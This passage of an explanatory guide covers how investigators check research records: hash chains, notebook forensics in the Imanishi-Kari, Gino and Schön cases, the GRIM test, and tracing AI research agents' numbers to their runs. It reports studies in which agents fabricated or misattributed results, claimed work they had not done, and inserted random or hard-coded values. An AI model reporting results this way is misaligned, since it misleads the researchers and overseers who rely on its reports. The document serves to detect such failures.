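An investigator can check the rows in order. Dividing 7,130 by 10,000 gives 71.3%, as the paper reports. The predictions file should contain 7,130 answers that match the correct labels. The cloud company's bill should include about 95 minutes of processor time on 3 March. Each check uses a different file, so anyone inventing the 71.3% would have to forge several records consistently.

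PROV-AGENT, an extension of PROV that Renan Souza and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds a specific category for calls to language models, which PROV lacks. It records the prompt, response and model alongside the tools and data in the same workflow. In the example, this makes it possible to find the request that launched run 17 and see what information the model had at the time.

Other designs extend the record to the claims in the paper. A claim-aware trace treats each claim as a separate entity and links it to its evidence, as the first row does for the accuracy. Ding and colleagues cite the ScientistOne system as a move towards explicit traces of this kind.

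It matters whether the connections are recorded by the agent or by a separate program. A program that launches every run can automatically note which code and data the run used. The first row is harder to automate because the agent puts the number into the paper while writing. If the agent itself fills in "derived from the metrics file", that entry is a self-report in a standard format, and the investigator has to check it like any other self-report.

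### Hash chains

A provenance record is also a file, and somebody could edit it later. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each time the software adds a record to the log, it computes a new hash from the previous hash and the new record together:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

Here H is the hash function, record_i is the new record, and h_(i−1) is the hash computed for the previous record. Because every hash depends on the previous one, the latest hash depends on the whole log.

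As a toy example, suppose that H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new record and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 1. The records are the accuracies of three runs in tenths of a percent, so 713 means 71.3%. The first hash is 7 × 1 + 713 = 720. The second is 7 × 720 + 698 = 5,738, which becomes 738. The last two columns contain the values after someone raises the first result to 73.0%.

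| Run | Original record | Original hash | Altered record | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 713 | 720 | 730 | 737 |
| 2 | 698 | 738 | 698 | 857 |
| 3 | 705 | 871 | 705 | 704 |

The records for the second and third runs are the same as before, but their hashes have changed. Anyone who knows that the final hash used to be 871 can tell that somebody has altered the log.

The comparison works only if an outsider has the old hash. An agent or researcher who controls the whole log could change the first result, recompute all three hashes and leave a chain that looks consistent. The software should send the latest hash to a party neither controls, such as a university archive or a public timestamping service. Frequent deposits help, because anyone who controls the log can still rewrite entries added since the last one.

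The toy function is too simple for real use because a forger could change the third record to 872 and still get 871. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second log with the same final hash.

Hash chains have two other weaknesses that a better hash function would not fix. A chain protects records only from later changes, so if an agent makes up an accuracy figure and the software logs it, the chain will preserve the false figure. The chain also cannot reveal a run that the software never logged. If an agent tried twenty settings on a second machine and logged only the best one, the record would be misleading even though the chain was intact. The computing company's bills might show the missing runs.

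### How often such records exist

Most public releases of AI research systems don't include enough for this kind of check. Of the 24 working systems in the survey by Ding and colleagues, 20 released code (83%) and 9 released seeds or execution traces (38%), so at least 11 released code without seeds or traces.

A system could also count toward the 38% with seeds alone, so the share with published traces may be well below that. An execution trace is better evidence than seeds that the original run took place. Ding and colleagues had a second person code the systems, and the two coders agreed more often about what a system had released than about interpretive questions, such as how autonomous it was. The figures on code and traces are therefore among the more reliable ones in the survey, although the sample is small.

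An investigator who has code but no traces is in roughly the same position as one who has a laboratory's protocol but no notebook. The code describes an experiment, but it doesn't establish that anyone ran it or that it produced the reported number.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Storage is a weak reason for not keeping logs. A session log of ten million tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), at about four characters each, takes up roughly 40 megabytes, less than a short video. Trained models are much larger: one with a billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 gigabytes, so saving ten versions in each of thirty runs would require 600 gigabytes. A laboratory could reasonably keep the logs, code, settings and result files for every run, but the trained models only for runs reported in a paper. Staff time may be a larger expense than storage, since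 someone has to index the material, protect it and answer requests for it.

Privacy is a better objection. An agent that opens a file of patient records may copy part of it into the session log, along with passwords or private emails it comes across. The law firm Jones Walker notes that a single exchange with a company's AI assistant can involve prompts, retrieved documents, outputs, system logs and metadata, and that privacy, security and legal staff all have an interest in them. A complete log may therefore be more sensitive than any single file it draws on.

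A laboratory can keep a log without publishing it. The software can encrypt the log and deposit only its latest hash with an outsider, and the institution can decrypt it if someone makes a credible allegation. A hash normally reveals nothing useful about a long document, but an outsider could discover a short record, such as a date of birth, by hashing every possible value until one matched. The software should therefore add a long, secret random string to the record before computing the hash.

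Trade secrecy is harder to deal with because the secrets often belong to a company that is not under investigation. A developer may regard its system prompt as valuable, and a provider may decline to release a model's internal reasoning. The institution cannot compel either company to cooperate, but it can negotiate for access in its contracts before any dispute arises, for example by requiring the provider to confirm the model version and preserve usage logs on request. It can also offer to let a committee read the material in confidence. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related obstacle, the lack of safe institutional frameworks for AI research systems to exchange findings drawn from sensitive or proprietary data.

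Some organisations limit the burden by keeping only records they have put to official use. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) takes this approach for American government agencies. A prompt is likely to be a federal record if an agency's system has saved it and staff have circulated it or used it for official purposes beyond personal convenience. Saved outputs qualify if the agency uses them for official business.

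Keeping only the records that were used would work badly for misconduct inquiries. A laboratory would save the runs behind the published table and discard the others. But leaving out unfavourable results can be falsification, and a committee would need the discarded runs to detect it.

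## Reading lab notebooks and data files

Once an institution has custody of the records, someone has to compare them with the paper. A discrepancy may mean that the experiment never took place, but it may also mean that the researcher kept untidy notes or mislabelled a file, or that the person comparing them misunderstood the science.

### What makes a notebook good evidence

A laboratory notebook is strongest as evidence when the researcher wrote each entry during the experiment or soon afterwards. The researcher did not yet know how later experiments would turn out or which result a referee would question, and so had less reason to shape the entry. An entry written a year later relies on memory, and the researcher may already know which results would support the paper.

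Dates and a fixed order help an investigator check the entries. A bound notebook with numbered pages shows when a page has been torn out and leaves no place to insert one later, protections that a loose-leaf binder lacks. Corrections should leave the original entry legible, which means striking through mistakes on paper and keeping every version in an electronic notebook. Some laboratories also have a colleague sign and date each page. A hash chain can protect a computer log in a similar way if its latest hash is stored elsewhere.

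A good notebook also includes failures. Contaminated cultures, broken detectors and abandoned ideas take up much of ordinary laboratory work, so a notebook with thirty successes and no failures is probably a selective record.

Many honest researchers keep notebooks that fall short of this. A poor notebook gives its owner less protection against an accusation, but it doesn't show that the accusation is true.

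### Four checks

An investigator can work through the records in this order:

1. **Does an entry exist for each reported experiment?** The investigator lists every experiment, figure and table in the paper and looks for the matching notes and data. The salmon paper at Iwate University failed here, because its authors had no record of how they had frozen the fish.
2. **Do the dates fit records that the researcher did not write?** These include instrument logs, booking calendars and purchase orders. If a notebook dates a test to 3 May and the supplier delivered the antibody for it on 20 May, either the date or the test is wrong.
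3. **Does the original data file match the published one?** A row-by-row comparison shows which values someone added, removed or changed, and whether the changes favoured the hypothesis.
4. **Do the numbers behave like measurements?** Real data contain random variation, and their averages have to be arithmetically possible.

The statistical check comes last because it depends most on assumptions about how the data should look. An investigator with the original file can sometimes explain in minutes a pattern that a statistician would spend weeks arguing about.

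### Dating the pages: Imanishi-Kari

The case of Thereza Imanishi-Kari, an immunologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shows how hard it is to date a notebook. In 1986 she, David Baltimore and four others reported in *Cell* that adding an antibody gene from another strain to mice changed the antibodies the mice made from their own genes. That May, Margot O'Toole, a postdoctoral fellow in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, found 17 pages in a colleague's notebook that seemed inconsistent with the paper.

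Scientists at Tufts University and MIT, and then a panel at the National Institutes of Health, found no misconduct by Imanishi-Kari, although the panel called for corrections. A congressional subcommittee asked the United States Secret Service, which has long experience with forged documents, to examine the notebooks. The Office of Research Integrity relied partly on that work in 1994 when it found that she had deliberately fabricated and falsified data. It proposed barring her from federal grants and contracts for ten years.

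She appealed, and the Departmental Appeals Board's *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996) describes the forensic evidence at length. Most of it concerned a notebook called I-1, which contained strips of printed tape from gamma counters. These machines measure a sample's radioactivity, which in these tests indicated how much antibody was present. The examiners compared the tapes with those in other MIT researchers' notebooks, eventually about 60 of them. Some tapes on pages dated 1985 were greenish, but no other notebook had a green tape dated later than January 1984. The green tapes also matched much older ones in typeface and ink.

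The examiners then compared the pages' paper and pen ink, and used an electrostatic device to reveal the faint impressions that writing on one sheet leaves on the sheet below. They concluded that Imanishi-Kari had produced several pages in 1986, after the *Cell* paper appeared, although the pages were dated 1984.

After a six-week hearing, the appeals panel decided that the Office of Research Integrity had not proved any of its charges. The examiners had assumed that I-1 was a chronological record made during the experiments, but Imanishi-Kari kept loose tapes in folders and around her office, often without dates, and pasted them onto pages months later. A page written in 1986 could therefore hold data from 1984. Baltimore and other colleagues described the same habits, and no witness contradicted them. She assembled the pages into a binder before giving them to the National Institutes of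 Health in 1988, on a lawyer's advice.

The comparison of tapes also had problems. MIT staff replaced broken printers without recording it, and users changed paper rolls and ribbons freely. Departing researchers usually took their notebooks with them, and many people threw their tapes away, so the absence of other green tapes from 1985 meant little. Western Union, a source of the tapes, had stopped seeing greenish ones around 1983 and 1984, but MIT could have been using up old stock. The ink tests could show that two tapes were printed with different ribbons, but not that they were printed with the same one, because hundreds of thousands of ribbons might share a formula.

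The Office of Research Integrity also presented statistical analyses of data that had not appeared in the *Cell* paper. The panel found that the analyses rested on unproved assumptions, including that results in this kind of experiment should be random. One of the office's statisticians testified that he would not conclude from the statistics alone that anyone had fabricated data. The panel also saw little motive to fabricate. Many of the disputed pages contained odd or conflicting results that did not help the paper, whereas one of the office's experts had testified that people who fake experiments usually produce data that are too sharp.

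A Secret Service examiner had argued that the tests were convincing together even though none was decisive alone. The panel answered that insignificant tests do not necessarily add up. They can if they are independent. For example, four independent findings, each twice as likely if the pages were false as if they were genuine, would have a combined likelihood ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. But the tests on the pages all depended on the belief that the pages were presented as dating from 1984, so they all lost most of their force when that belief proved wrong.

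The records did not establish that every disputed result was genuine either. The Departmental Appeals Board acknowledged that no hearing can completely rule out improper action and that some of the anomalies might never be explained. Imanishi-Kari had offered to let doubters repeat the experiments in her laboratory, but as far as the panel knew, nobody had accepted.

### Comparing versions of a file: Gino

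Electronic data avoid some of these difficulties because earlier versions often survive, for instance on a survey website or attached to an old email. Harvard University relied on such versions when it investigated Francesca Gino, a Harvard Business School professor who studied dishonesty. In 2021 the university received allegations about four of her studies from Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons, who write the blog *Data Colada*.

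Harvard's investigators hired an outside forensic firm to compare earlier data files with the files behind the papers. Their report, made public through Gino's lawsuit in March 2024, describes differences between the versions that strengthened the published results. The committee found that she committed misconduct.

This comparison can show that values changed, but not by itself who changed them or why. Researchers legitimately remove duplicate entries, correct typing errors and exclude participants who ignored the instructions. An investigator therefore needs to find out the reason for each change and should check whether the researchers applied the same rule to every participant. Removing inattentive participants only when their answers went against the hypothesis would be suspect.

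Gino denies the accusations. Il Fatto Quotidiano's *La professoressa italiana di Harvard accusata di aver manipolato alcuni studi* (2023) quotes her as saying that she had never falsified data and that her accusers had relied entirely on inference, supposition and implausible leaps of logic. She suggested to Harvard's committee that research assistants had made honest errors, or that someone with access to her computer or files had tampered with them. The committee found neither explanation persuasive.

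Both explanations can be tested in principle. Careless errors by assistants should not mostly favour the hypothesis. Tampering might leave a trace in login records or file histories, although these may no longer exist years later. An outsider would also have needed to know each study's hypothesis and have access to the right file before publication.

Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. On 2 November 2026 a federal judge, Myong Joun, ruled for Harvard on all eight claims in her lawsuit (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). The claims included breach of contract and sex discrimination (Flaherty, 2026, *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino’s Tenure Case*). The ruling cancelled a trial planned for December.

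Later that month Gino asked the judge to reconsider the contract claim. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling in Harvard Lawsuit*, report that her lawyers argued the judge had applied a standard neither side proposed. The lawyers cited a Massachusetts decision that allows a court to review an employer's reasons independently when the contract does not require it to defer to the employer. Their argument concerns how closely a judge should examine Harvard's decision. The forensic comparison has not gone before a jury, so the case against her still rests on Harvard's investigation.

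### Repeated curves: Schön

An investigator can sometimes test numbers even when the original files are gone. Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported around 2000 and 2001 that organic materials could act as superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. Other groups could not reproduce the results. In spring 2002, physicists noticed that figures in different papers looked suspiciously similar, and Bell Labs appointed a five-person committee led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University.

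Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) found in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* that Schön had not systematically kept proper laboratory records. He had deleted almost all his raw data files, reportedly because his old computer lacked memory. No colleague had witnessed any of the most significant results, and no working devices remained. But electronic drafts of many papers still contained the processed numbers behind the figures, so the committee could examine those point by point.

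One figure showed the electrical resistance of polythiophene, a plastic, as it cooled. The two lowest curves supposedly came from measurements at different densities of electric charge. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reports the committee's finding that dividing one of these curves by 3.96 gave the other, except at a single point. According to APS, the American Physical Society, the measurements matched down to the smallest bumps of random noise. Noise differs with each measurement, even on the same sample, so two separate experiments would not produce the same bumps. The committee concluded that the curves could not all be real data. Schön agreed that the data were invalid but could not explain how they had arisen.

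In another figure, from a paper on carbon-60 (a molecule of 60 carbon atoms), part of a curve came from a mathematical formula. Schön said he had measured the effect but "felt that a smoother curve would look much better". In an unpublished paper on thin insulating films, the results were so precise that he would have needed about 5,000 measurements to obtain them. They also followed a bell curve closely, although the committee expected a different distribution.

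The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined. Six others were troubling but lacked compelling evidence of misconduct, and two had no clear relationship to publications. Schön said his reuse of whole data sets could have been an honest mistake. The committee thought it happened too often to be one, and that he had shown at least reckless disregard for the data.

The surviving files proved that particular figures were false, but they did not establish whether Schön had seen the effects he described, as he maintained he had. Without raw data, devices or witnesses, Beasley and colleagues could neither confirm nor refute the scientific claims directly. They still found misconduct, because presenting a formula or an old curve as a new measurement is falsification even if the effect is real. Bell Labs fired Schön and, according to Physics Today, began requiring researchers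 to strike out changes in computer files and archive the files.

### An impossible average

Some checks need only the published paper. Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) in 2016 to check whether a reported average is arithmetically possible.

Suppose a paper reports that 20 people rated their happiness from 1 to 7 in whole numbers, and that the mean was 3.47. The 20 answers must add up to a whole number, but a mean of 3.47 would require a total of 3.47 × 20 = 69.4. A total of 69 would give a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 would give 3.50, so no set of 20 whole-number answers has a mean of 3.47.

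There may still be an innocent explanation. If one person skipped the question, 19 answers totaling 66 would average 66 ÷ 19 = 3.474, which rounds to 3.47. If each person's score was the average of three questions, the 60 answers could total 208, and 208 ÷ 60 = 3.467 also rounds to 3.47. The original data file would show whether either had happened.

The test also misses many invented numbers. Of the 100 possible two-digit endings, 20 are multiples of 0.05, so a mean chosen at random has a one in five chance of passing. The chance that three such means all pass is one in 125. With 100 or more whole-number answers, every mean to two decimal places is possible, so the test is useless.

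A failed test is weak evidence of misconduct on its own. Brown and Heathers were able to apply it to 71 psychology articles and found at least one impossible mean in about half of them. If ordinary articles fail that often, the likelihood ratio is only about 2 even if every fabricated article fails. The test is more useful for choosing which data to request.

### An agent's notes and a program's output

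An AI research agent may leave both notes and results files, often as text files in the same folder. The notes resemble a lab notebook written by the accused. A results file saved by a program, such as one that tested an image classifier, resembles a printout from an instrument.

The program's file deserves more weight than the note because a correct testing program counts the right answers and divides by the number of images, whatever the agent expected. A language model writes a note by generating text that fits what came before it, and nothing in that process forces a number in the note to equal the experiment's result. An investigator can also rerun the program on the saved predictions and check whether the result is the same.

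In the Imanishi-Kari case, the tests gave no reason to doubt that gamma counters had printed her tapes. The dispute was about when they had printed them. A program's output can likewise be genuine but come from a different experiment than the one in the paper, so tracing each number to its run is a separate task from checking that the output is genuine.

But an agent often writes the program that produces its results, whereas Imanishi-Kari did not build the gamma counters. When it does, the investigator has to inspect the program as well as its output. The table ranks records by how much control the agent normally has over them, from most to least.

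| Record | Laboratory counterpart | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's notes or summary | Notebook written by the accused | The agent writes something untrue |
| Output of a program the agent wrote | Reading from a home-made instrument | The code contains an error or supplies an invented value |
| Output of an outside scoring program that the agent cannot edit | Reading from a commercial instrument | The agent gives it the wrong predictions |
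| Cloud company's record of the job | Usage log kept by another department | It shows that a job ran, but not what the job measured |

Code can leave a real output file with a misleading result even if it contains no obviously invented number. It may record a default value when a calculation crashes, or average only the runs that finished. It may test the classifier on its training images, which usually makes the accuracy look better. In the systems that Kuznetsov and colleagues built, agents' code sometimes filled in random numbers when a download failed. The investigator should read the version of the code that ran, then recalculate the reported figure from the saved predictions with a program that the agent did not write.

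The four checks for a laboratory also work here, with some changes. Each reported experiment should have a run, the run's times should fit the cloud company's records, and the table in the paper should match the result file. The GRIM test applies to accuracy as well. With 250 test images, accuracy must be a multiple of 0.4%, so a single run could score 71.2% or 71.6% but not 71.3%. An average over four runs could be 71.3%, which is 713 correct answers out of 1,000.

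Identical noise in two computational runs needs more careful interpretation than it did in Schön's case. Runs with the same code, data, settings and random seed can match to the last digit without any misconduct, because the seed fixes the random choices. But if the paper describes them as runs of different methods or with different seeds, the match needs an explanation.

An agent's notes are still worth reading. If the session log shows that the agent chose its main measure of success before the first run, it did not pick that measure because the results looked good. Dates need the same caution as in the Imanishi-Kari case. Many agents write a summary at the end of a project, so a late date on that file is not a sign of tampering. Notes can also reveal missing evidence. If they record a crash in run 12 and the results folder skips from run 11 to run 13, the investigator knows to ask for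 the run 12 files.

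## Tracing an agent's reported numbers to its runs

Few agents leave a complete record of which run produced each reported number, so an investigator usually has to reconstruct it from the paper and the working directory.

### What the paper alone reveals

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In one experiment, they secretly reversed some of the correct answers in a classification task and gave it to the systems. With 20% of the test answers reversed, even a perfect method should score only about 80%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in two of its ten runs at that level. In those runs and three others, it had often used a smaller sample of the data or generated its own, and the final papers did not always disclose this.

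Luo and colleagues then measured how well a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of flaw. For each flaw they assembled 200 research projects, half of which contained it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They first gave the model only the paper, then the paper with the logs and code.

| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
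| Choosing unsuitable test datasets, such as easy ones | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data into the training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Reporting whichever measure of success looks best | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Trying several methods on the test data and reporting the best | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

When the model saw only the paper, it flagged 47% of the flawed projects and 44.3% of the sound ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.47/0.443, or about 1.06, so a flag was almost no evidence that a project was flawed. With logs and code, the model flagged 78.3% of the flawed projects and 30% of the sound ones, a ratio of 2.6. That is an improvement, but a committee could not rely on a method that flags almost a third of sound work.

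Luo and colleagues also planted some of the flaws themselves, where the systems had not leaked test data or misused a measure often enough. For data leakage, they edited the code to train on the test set, then changed the logs to match. An agent that hid a leak would leave less evidence than these planted leaks did.

### Nine agents on fifteen research problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) checked papers against their files on a larger scale and with newer models. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, helped set 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Each problem was an unpublished follow-up to an existing paper, with a list of conditions a good follow-up had to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions. The agents had no time limit, and their instructions included the integrity rules,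 such as the requirement that every number in the paper trace to a log entry.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then served as the LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's work. It graded each submission against the conditions four times, and a submission met a criterion only if at least three of the four gradings passed it. A submission had to meet every integrity criterion to get through the integrity gate.

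Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed. GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents, produced 11 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced 6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produced 4. The other six agents, three from Anthropic and three with openly published model weights, produced none. Lee and colleagues also tried a looser rule that required submissions to meet only 90% of the criteria. The three successful agents then had 13, 9 and 9 passing submissions, but the other six still had none, so one small slip per paper doesn't explain their failures.

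Among the 114 failures, the judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and claims of work the agent had not completed in 68. A submission could have more than one of these problems. Only two presented hard-coded results (values typed into the program) as computed.

According to Lee and colleagues, an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench (2025), reported fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of its coding-agent tasks. This is close to the 84% of submissions that failed the integrity gate, but the two tests used different agents, problems and criteria. Neither figure shows how papers failed, because an agent that invents an experiment may receive the same verdict as one that copies a figure from the wrong line of a real results file.

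Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tried to separate these cases. They started with the judge's 2,376 verdicts on individual integrity criteria, 469 of which were failures. Paper and code disagreed in 52% of the checks that compared them, and 38% of the checks for traceable numbers failed. Only 1% of the checks for hard-coded values failed, and the rate was the same for checks on the use of outside code.

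Many of the mismatches were too small for a reader to suspect. One paper reported 400 passes through the training data, but the logs recorded 320. Another reported ten random seeds, but the agent had run nine. A third described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied. The failure rate on the comparison of paper and code was lowest for GPT-6 Astra, at 0%, and highest for the six agents that never passed the gate, at 56% to 84%.

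Longer runs tended to have worse integrity scores, perhaps because they leave messier records, but run length made no measurable difference once Alfaqeeh and colleagues accounted for the agent and the problem.

### Misattributed numbers

A misattributed number is a reported value that exists in the files but belongs to a different experiment, measure or run. To find out how common these are, Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from 18 submissions and compared them by hand with the agents' result files. Of these, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors rather than reported results. The other 211 divided as follows:

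| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the result that the paper describes | 158 |
| In the files, but belonging to something else | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were somewhere in the agent's files. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had already approved. After weighting the results to represent all the numbers in the papers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated the share at 81%.

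Papers misattributed numbers in several ways. One gave 0.045 as the error of its new method, but the matching value in the files was a standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary, from a different experiment. Another credited its new method with the baseline's score of 0.9992. A third reported an average over three seeds when the value came from only one. A figure of 1.57, reported as the factor by which a quantum circuit had grown, matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

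The six numbers that were not in the files do not prove fabrication either. Some were quoted from earlier publications, and others appeared to come from calculations that the agent made while writing and never saved.

Two members of the research team did the labelling. They agreed on 93.8% of the 48 numbers that both labelled, but only after the first annotator had revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, 15 matched. The other five all changed towards misattribution, so the true number of misattributed values may be somewhat higher.

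Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical failure in this benchmark is misattribution rather than invention. One of their own tests shows that the count of 47 is weaker evidence for this than it seems. They raised each of 1,351 numbers from the papers by seven units in its last digit, so that 0.8749 would become 0.8756. About 88% of these deliberately wrong numbers still matched something in the agent's files, because the files contain so many values.

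If an agent had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 would still have appeared in the files, assuming invented numbers match by chance as often as the altered ones did. Invented numbers might match less often, because the altered numbers were all close to values the agent had reported, most of which were real. But finding a number in the files is weak evidence of where the agent got it.

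Which quantity the reported value matches is better evidence. If it matches the same measurement on the baseline method, the agent probably confused two columns, whereas a match with a timer looks like coincidence. The session log might settle the question by showing which files the agent had read before it wrote the number. The files alone cannot show whether the agent knew that its report was wrong.

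### How the checker works

A simple search would accept most misattributed numbers, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program to test whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. The program contains no language model, so it returns the same output every time and an investigator can inspect each step.

The program first extracts every number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It skips whole numbers because most are counts or years. It stores each number in ordinary text with the surrounding 160 characters, and each number in a table with its row label, column header and caption.

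It then searches the agent's result files for the same value. It does not search the code, the agent's notes or the paper itself. A value in a file matches if it rounds to the number in the paper:

|λu − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

Here v is the number in the paper, d is its number of decimal places, and u is the value in the file. The multiplier λ is normally 1, but for percentages the program also tries 100, so that 8.04% can match 0.0804. If the paper reports 0.8749, the allowed difference is 0.00005. A value of 0.87487 in a file differs by 0.00003, so it matches.

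The next step compares words. Each value in a file has a context too, such as its name, the line it appears on and the name of the file. The program scores the overlap between the two contexts:

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

C is the set of words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of words attached to the value in the file. The numerator counts the words they share, and |C ∪ E| counts all the different words in both. If the paper's context has 9 words, the file's has 10, and they share 3, there are 16 different words in total and the score is 3 / (4 × 3) = 0.25. If the file's context had 30 words but still shared only 3, there would be 36 different words and the score would fall to 3 / (6 × 3) = 0.17. The larger denominator stops a long, general description from scoring well against everything.

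The program keeps the highest score, S, among the matching values. It leaves out long lists of raw data at this stage because a summary figure rarely comes from one.

A high score could still be a coincidence, especially in a file full of similar results with similar names. The program therefore repeats the search with decoys, which are false values close to the real one:

v_k = v + k × 10^(−d), for k = ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8 and ±10

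For 0.8749, the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The program scores each in the same context as the original number and calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least S) / (1 + number of decoys)

With ten decoys, p is 1/11 (about 0.09) if none scores as high as the real number, and 2/11 (about 0.18) if one does.

The program certifies a number if S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1, so with ten decoys, one successful decoy prevents certification. It labels a number "untraced" if no value matches outside the raw data, and "unattributed" if a value matches but the number fails either test. The table shows these steps for two numbers from the benchmark.

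| Step | 0.8749 | 0.1000 |
|---|---|---|
| What the paper reports | An entropy, in bits, from a physics simulation | The result of an encoder, a part of a neural network |
| Matching values in the files | 2 | 24 |
| Best match | 0.87487, under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits" | A training setting |
| Score (at least 0.12 needed) | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Decoys | None scored as high | Irrelevant, since the score is too low |
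| Verdict | Certified | Unattributed |

The human annotators agreed that the entropy was traceable and the encoder's result was misattributed. A plain search would have accepted both numbers, and the 24 matches might have made the misattributed one look better supported than the traceable one.

### How far to trust a verdict

Annotators judged 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified in the labelled sample to be traceable (92%). The result was similar on submissions that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had set aside until the design was final, where 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. They had also fixed the two limits before anyone labelled a number.

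The word comparison is the main safeguard against misattributed numbers. Removing the decoys would have left precision at 92% and let the program certify more traceable numbers. But the decoys protect against false values. Of the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered, the program certified 18.9% without the decoy test and 1.3% with it. An investigator who suspects that numbers were invented should therefore keep the decoys, even though the program will certify somewhat fewer traceable numbers.

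The program certifies only about a third of the traceable numbers. An estimated 57% of the numbers it did not certify in the set-aside submissions were traceable, as were 72% in the earlier sample. The program can miss a traceable number when a sentence reports several results, which dilutes the overlap of words, or when a file gives the right value an uninformative name. Failure to certify a number is therefore a reason to check it by hand. In the set-aside submissions, about 31% of all numbers lacked support, compared with 43% of the uncertified ones, so lack of certification raised the probability of a problem only modestly.

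Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the program on 99 complete submissions containing 14,577 numbers. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how traceable the agents' numbers were, because in the labelled sample the program found about half of the traceable numbers both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the others.

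That explanation is doubtful. They had chosen the sample so that certified numbers made up about 40% of it, which would tend to make the agents look alike. If 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers were certified and 92% of those were correct, the program must have found at least 70% of that agent's traceable numbers, twice its usual rate. Part of the gap probably reflects clearer names in the OpenAI agents' files. The comparison included only four of GPT-6 Astra's submissions, with 113 numbers in total.

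Claude Opus 5.5 was an unusual case because the LLM judge gave it high marks for integrity, but the program certified only 14% of its numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues offer a hypothesis: the judge applied only about 2.4 criteria on tracing numbers to each submission, so it may have checked the main results and missed problems elsewhere. But a manual check of 14 uncertified numbers found that some were traceable and that the agent had calculated others while writing.

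### Language models as verifiers and judges

A language model can read context more flexibly than a program that counts shared words. Alfaqeeh and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to label each number, using the same instructions and evidence as the human annotators. Claude recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, far more than the program, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The program wrongly certified 7 of all 53 unsupported numbers.

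The program and the language model both accepted 52 of the numbers that had not been used to tune either method, and 51 of those 52 were traceable. An investigator could accept the numbers the program certifies, then use the language model to rank the rest for human review. The model's approval should not be the last check, because the error it is most likely to miss is a plausible number from the wrong row, which a tired reader would also find hard to spot.

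LLM judges of whole papers also disagree with one another. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the benchmark submissions using the same instructions and criteria as GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 on integrity, compared with GPT-6 Astra's six. The two judges agreed on 22 submissions. Of the other eight, Claude Opus 5.5 passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

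Bias towards a judge's own developer could explain some of this. Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra towards every group of agents, and most of all towards Anthropic's, but the sample was small and the difference between groups was not statistically significant. Both judges found the fewest failures in the OpenAI group, which is some evidence against the idea that the OpenAI judge favours OpenAI's agents. The judges also ran in different software with different access to the files, so their disagreement may not be due only to the models. Nobody settled the disputed criteria by hand, so it is unclear which judge was right more often.

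An LLM judge can also give different verdicts on the same paper. Lee and colleagues had each model grade the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra reached the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 69.2%. One failed criterion fails the whole paper, so a different result on one criterion can reverse the verdict. The specific mismatch a judge identifies, such as 320 passes instead of 400, is therefore much more useful as evidence than the overall pass or fail, and an investigator should confirm it in the files.

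### Checking the code as well as the files

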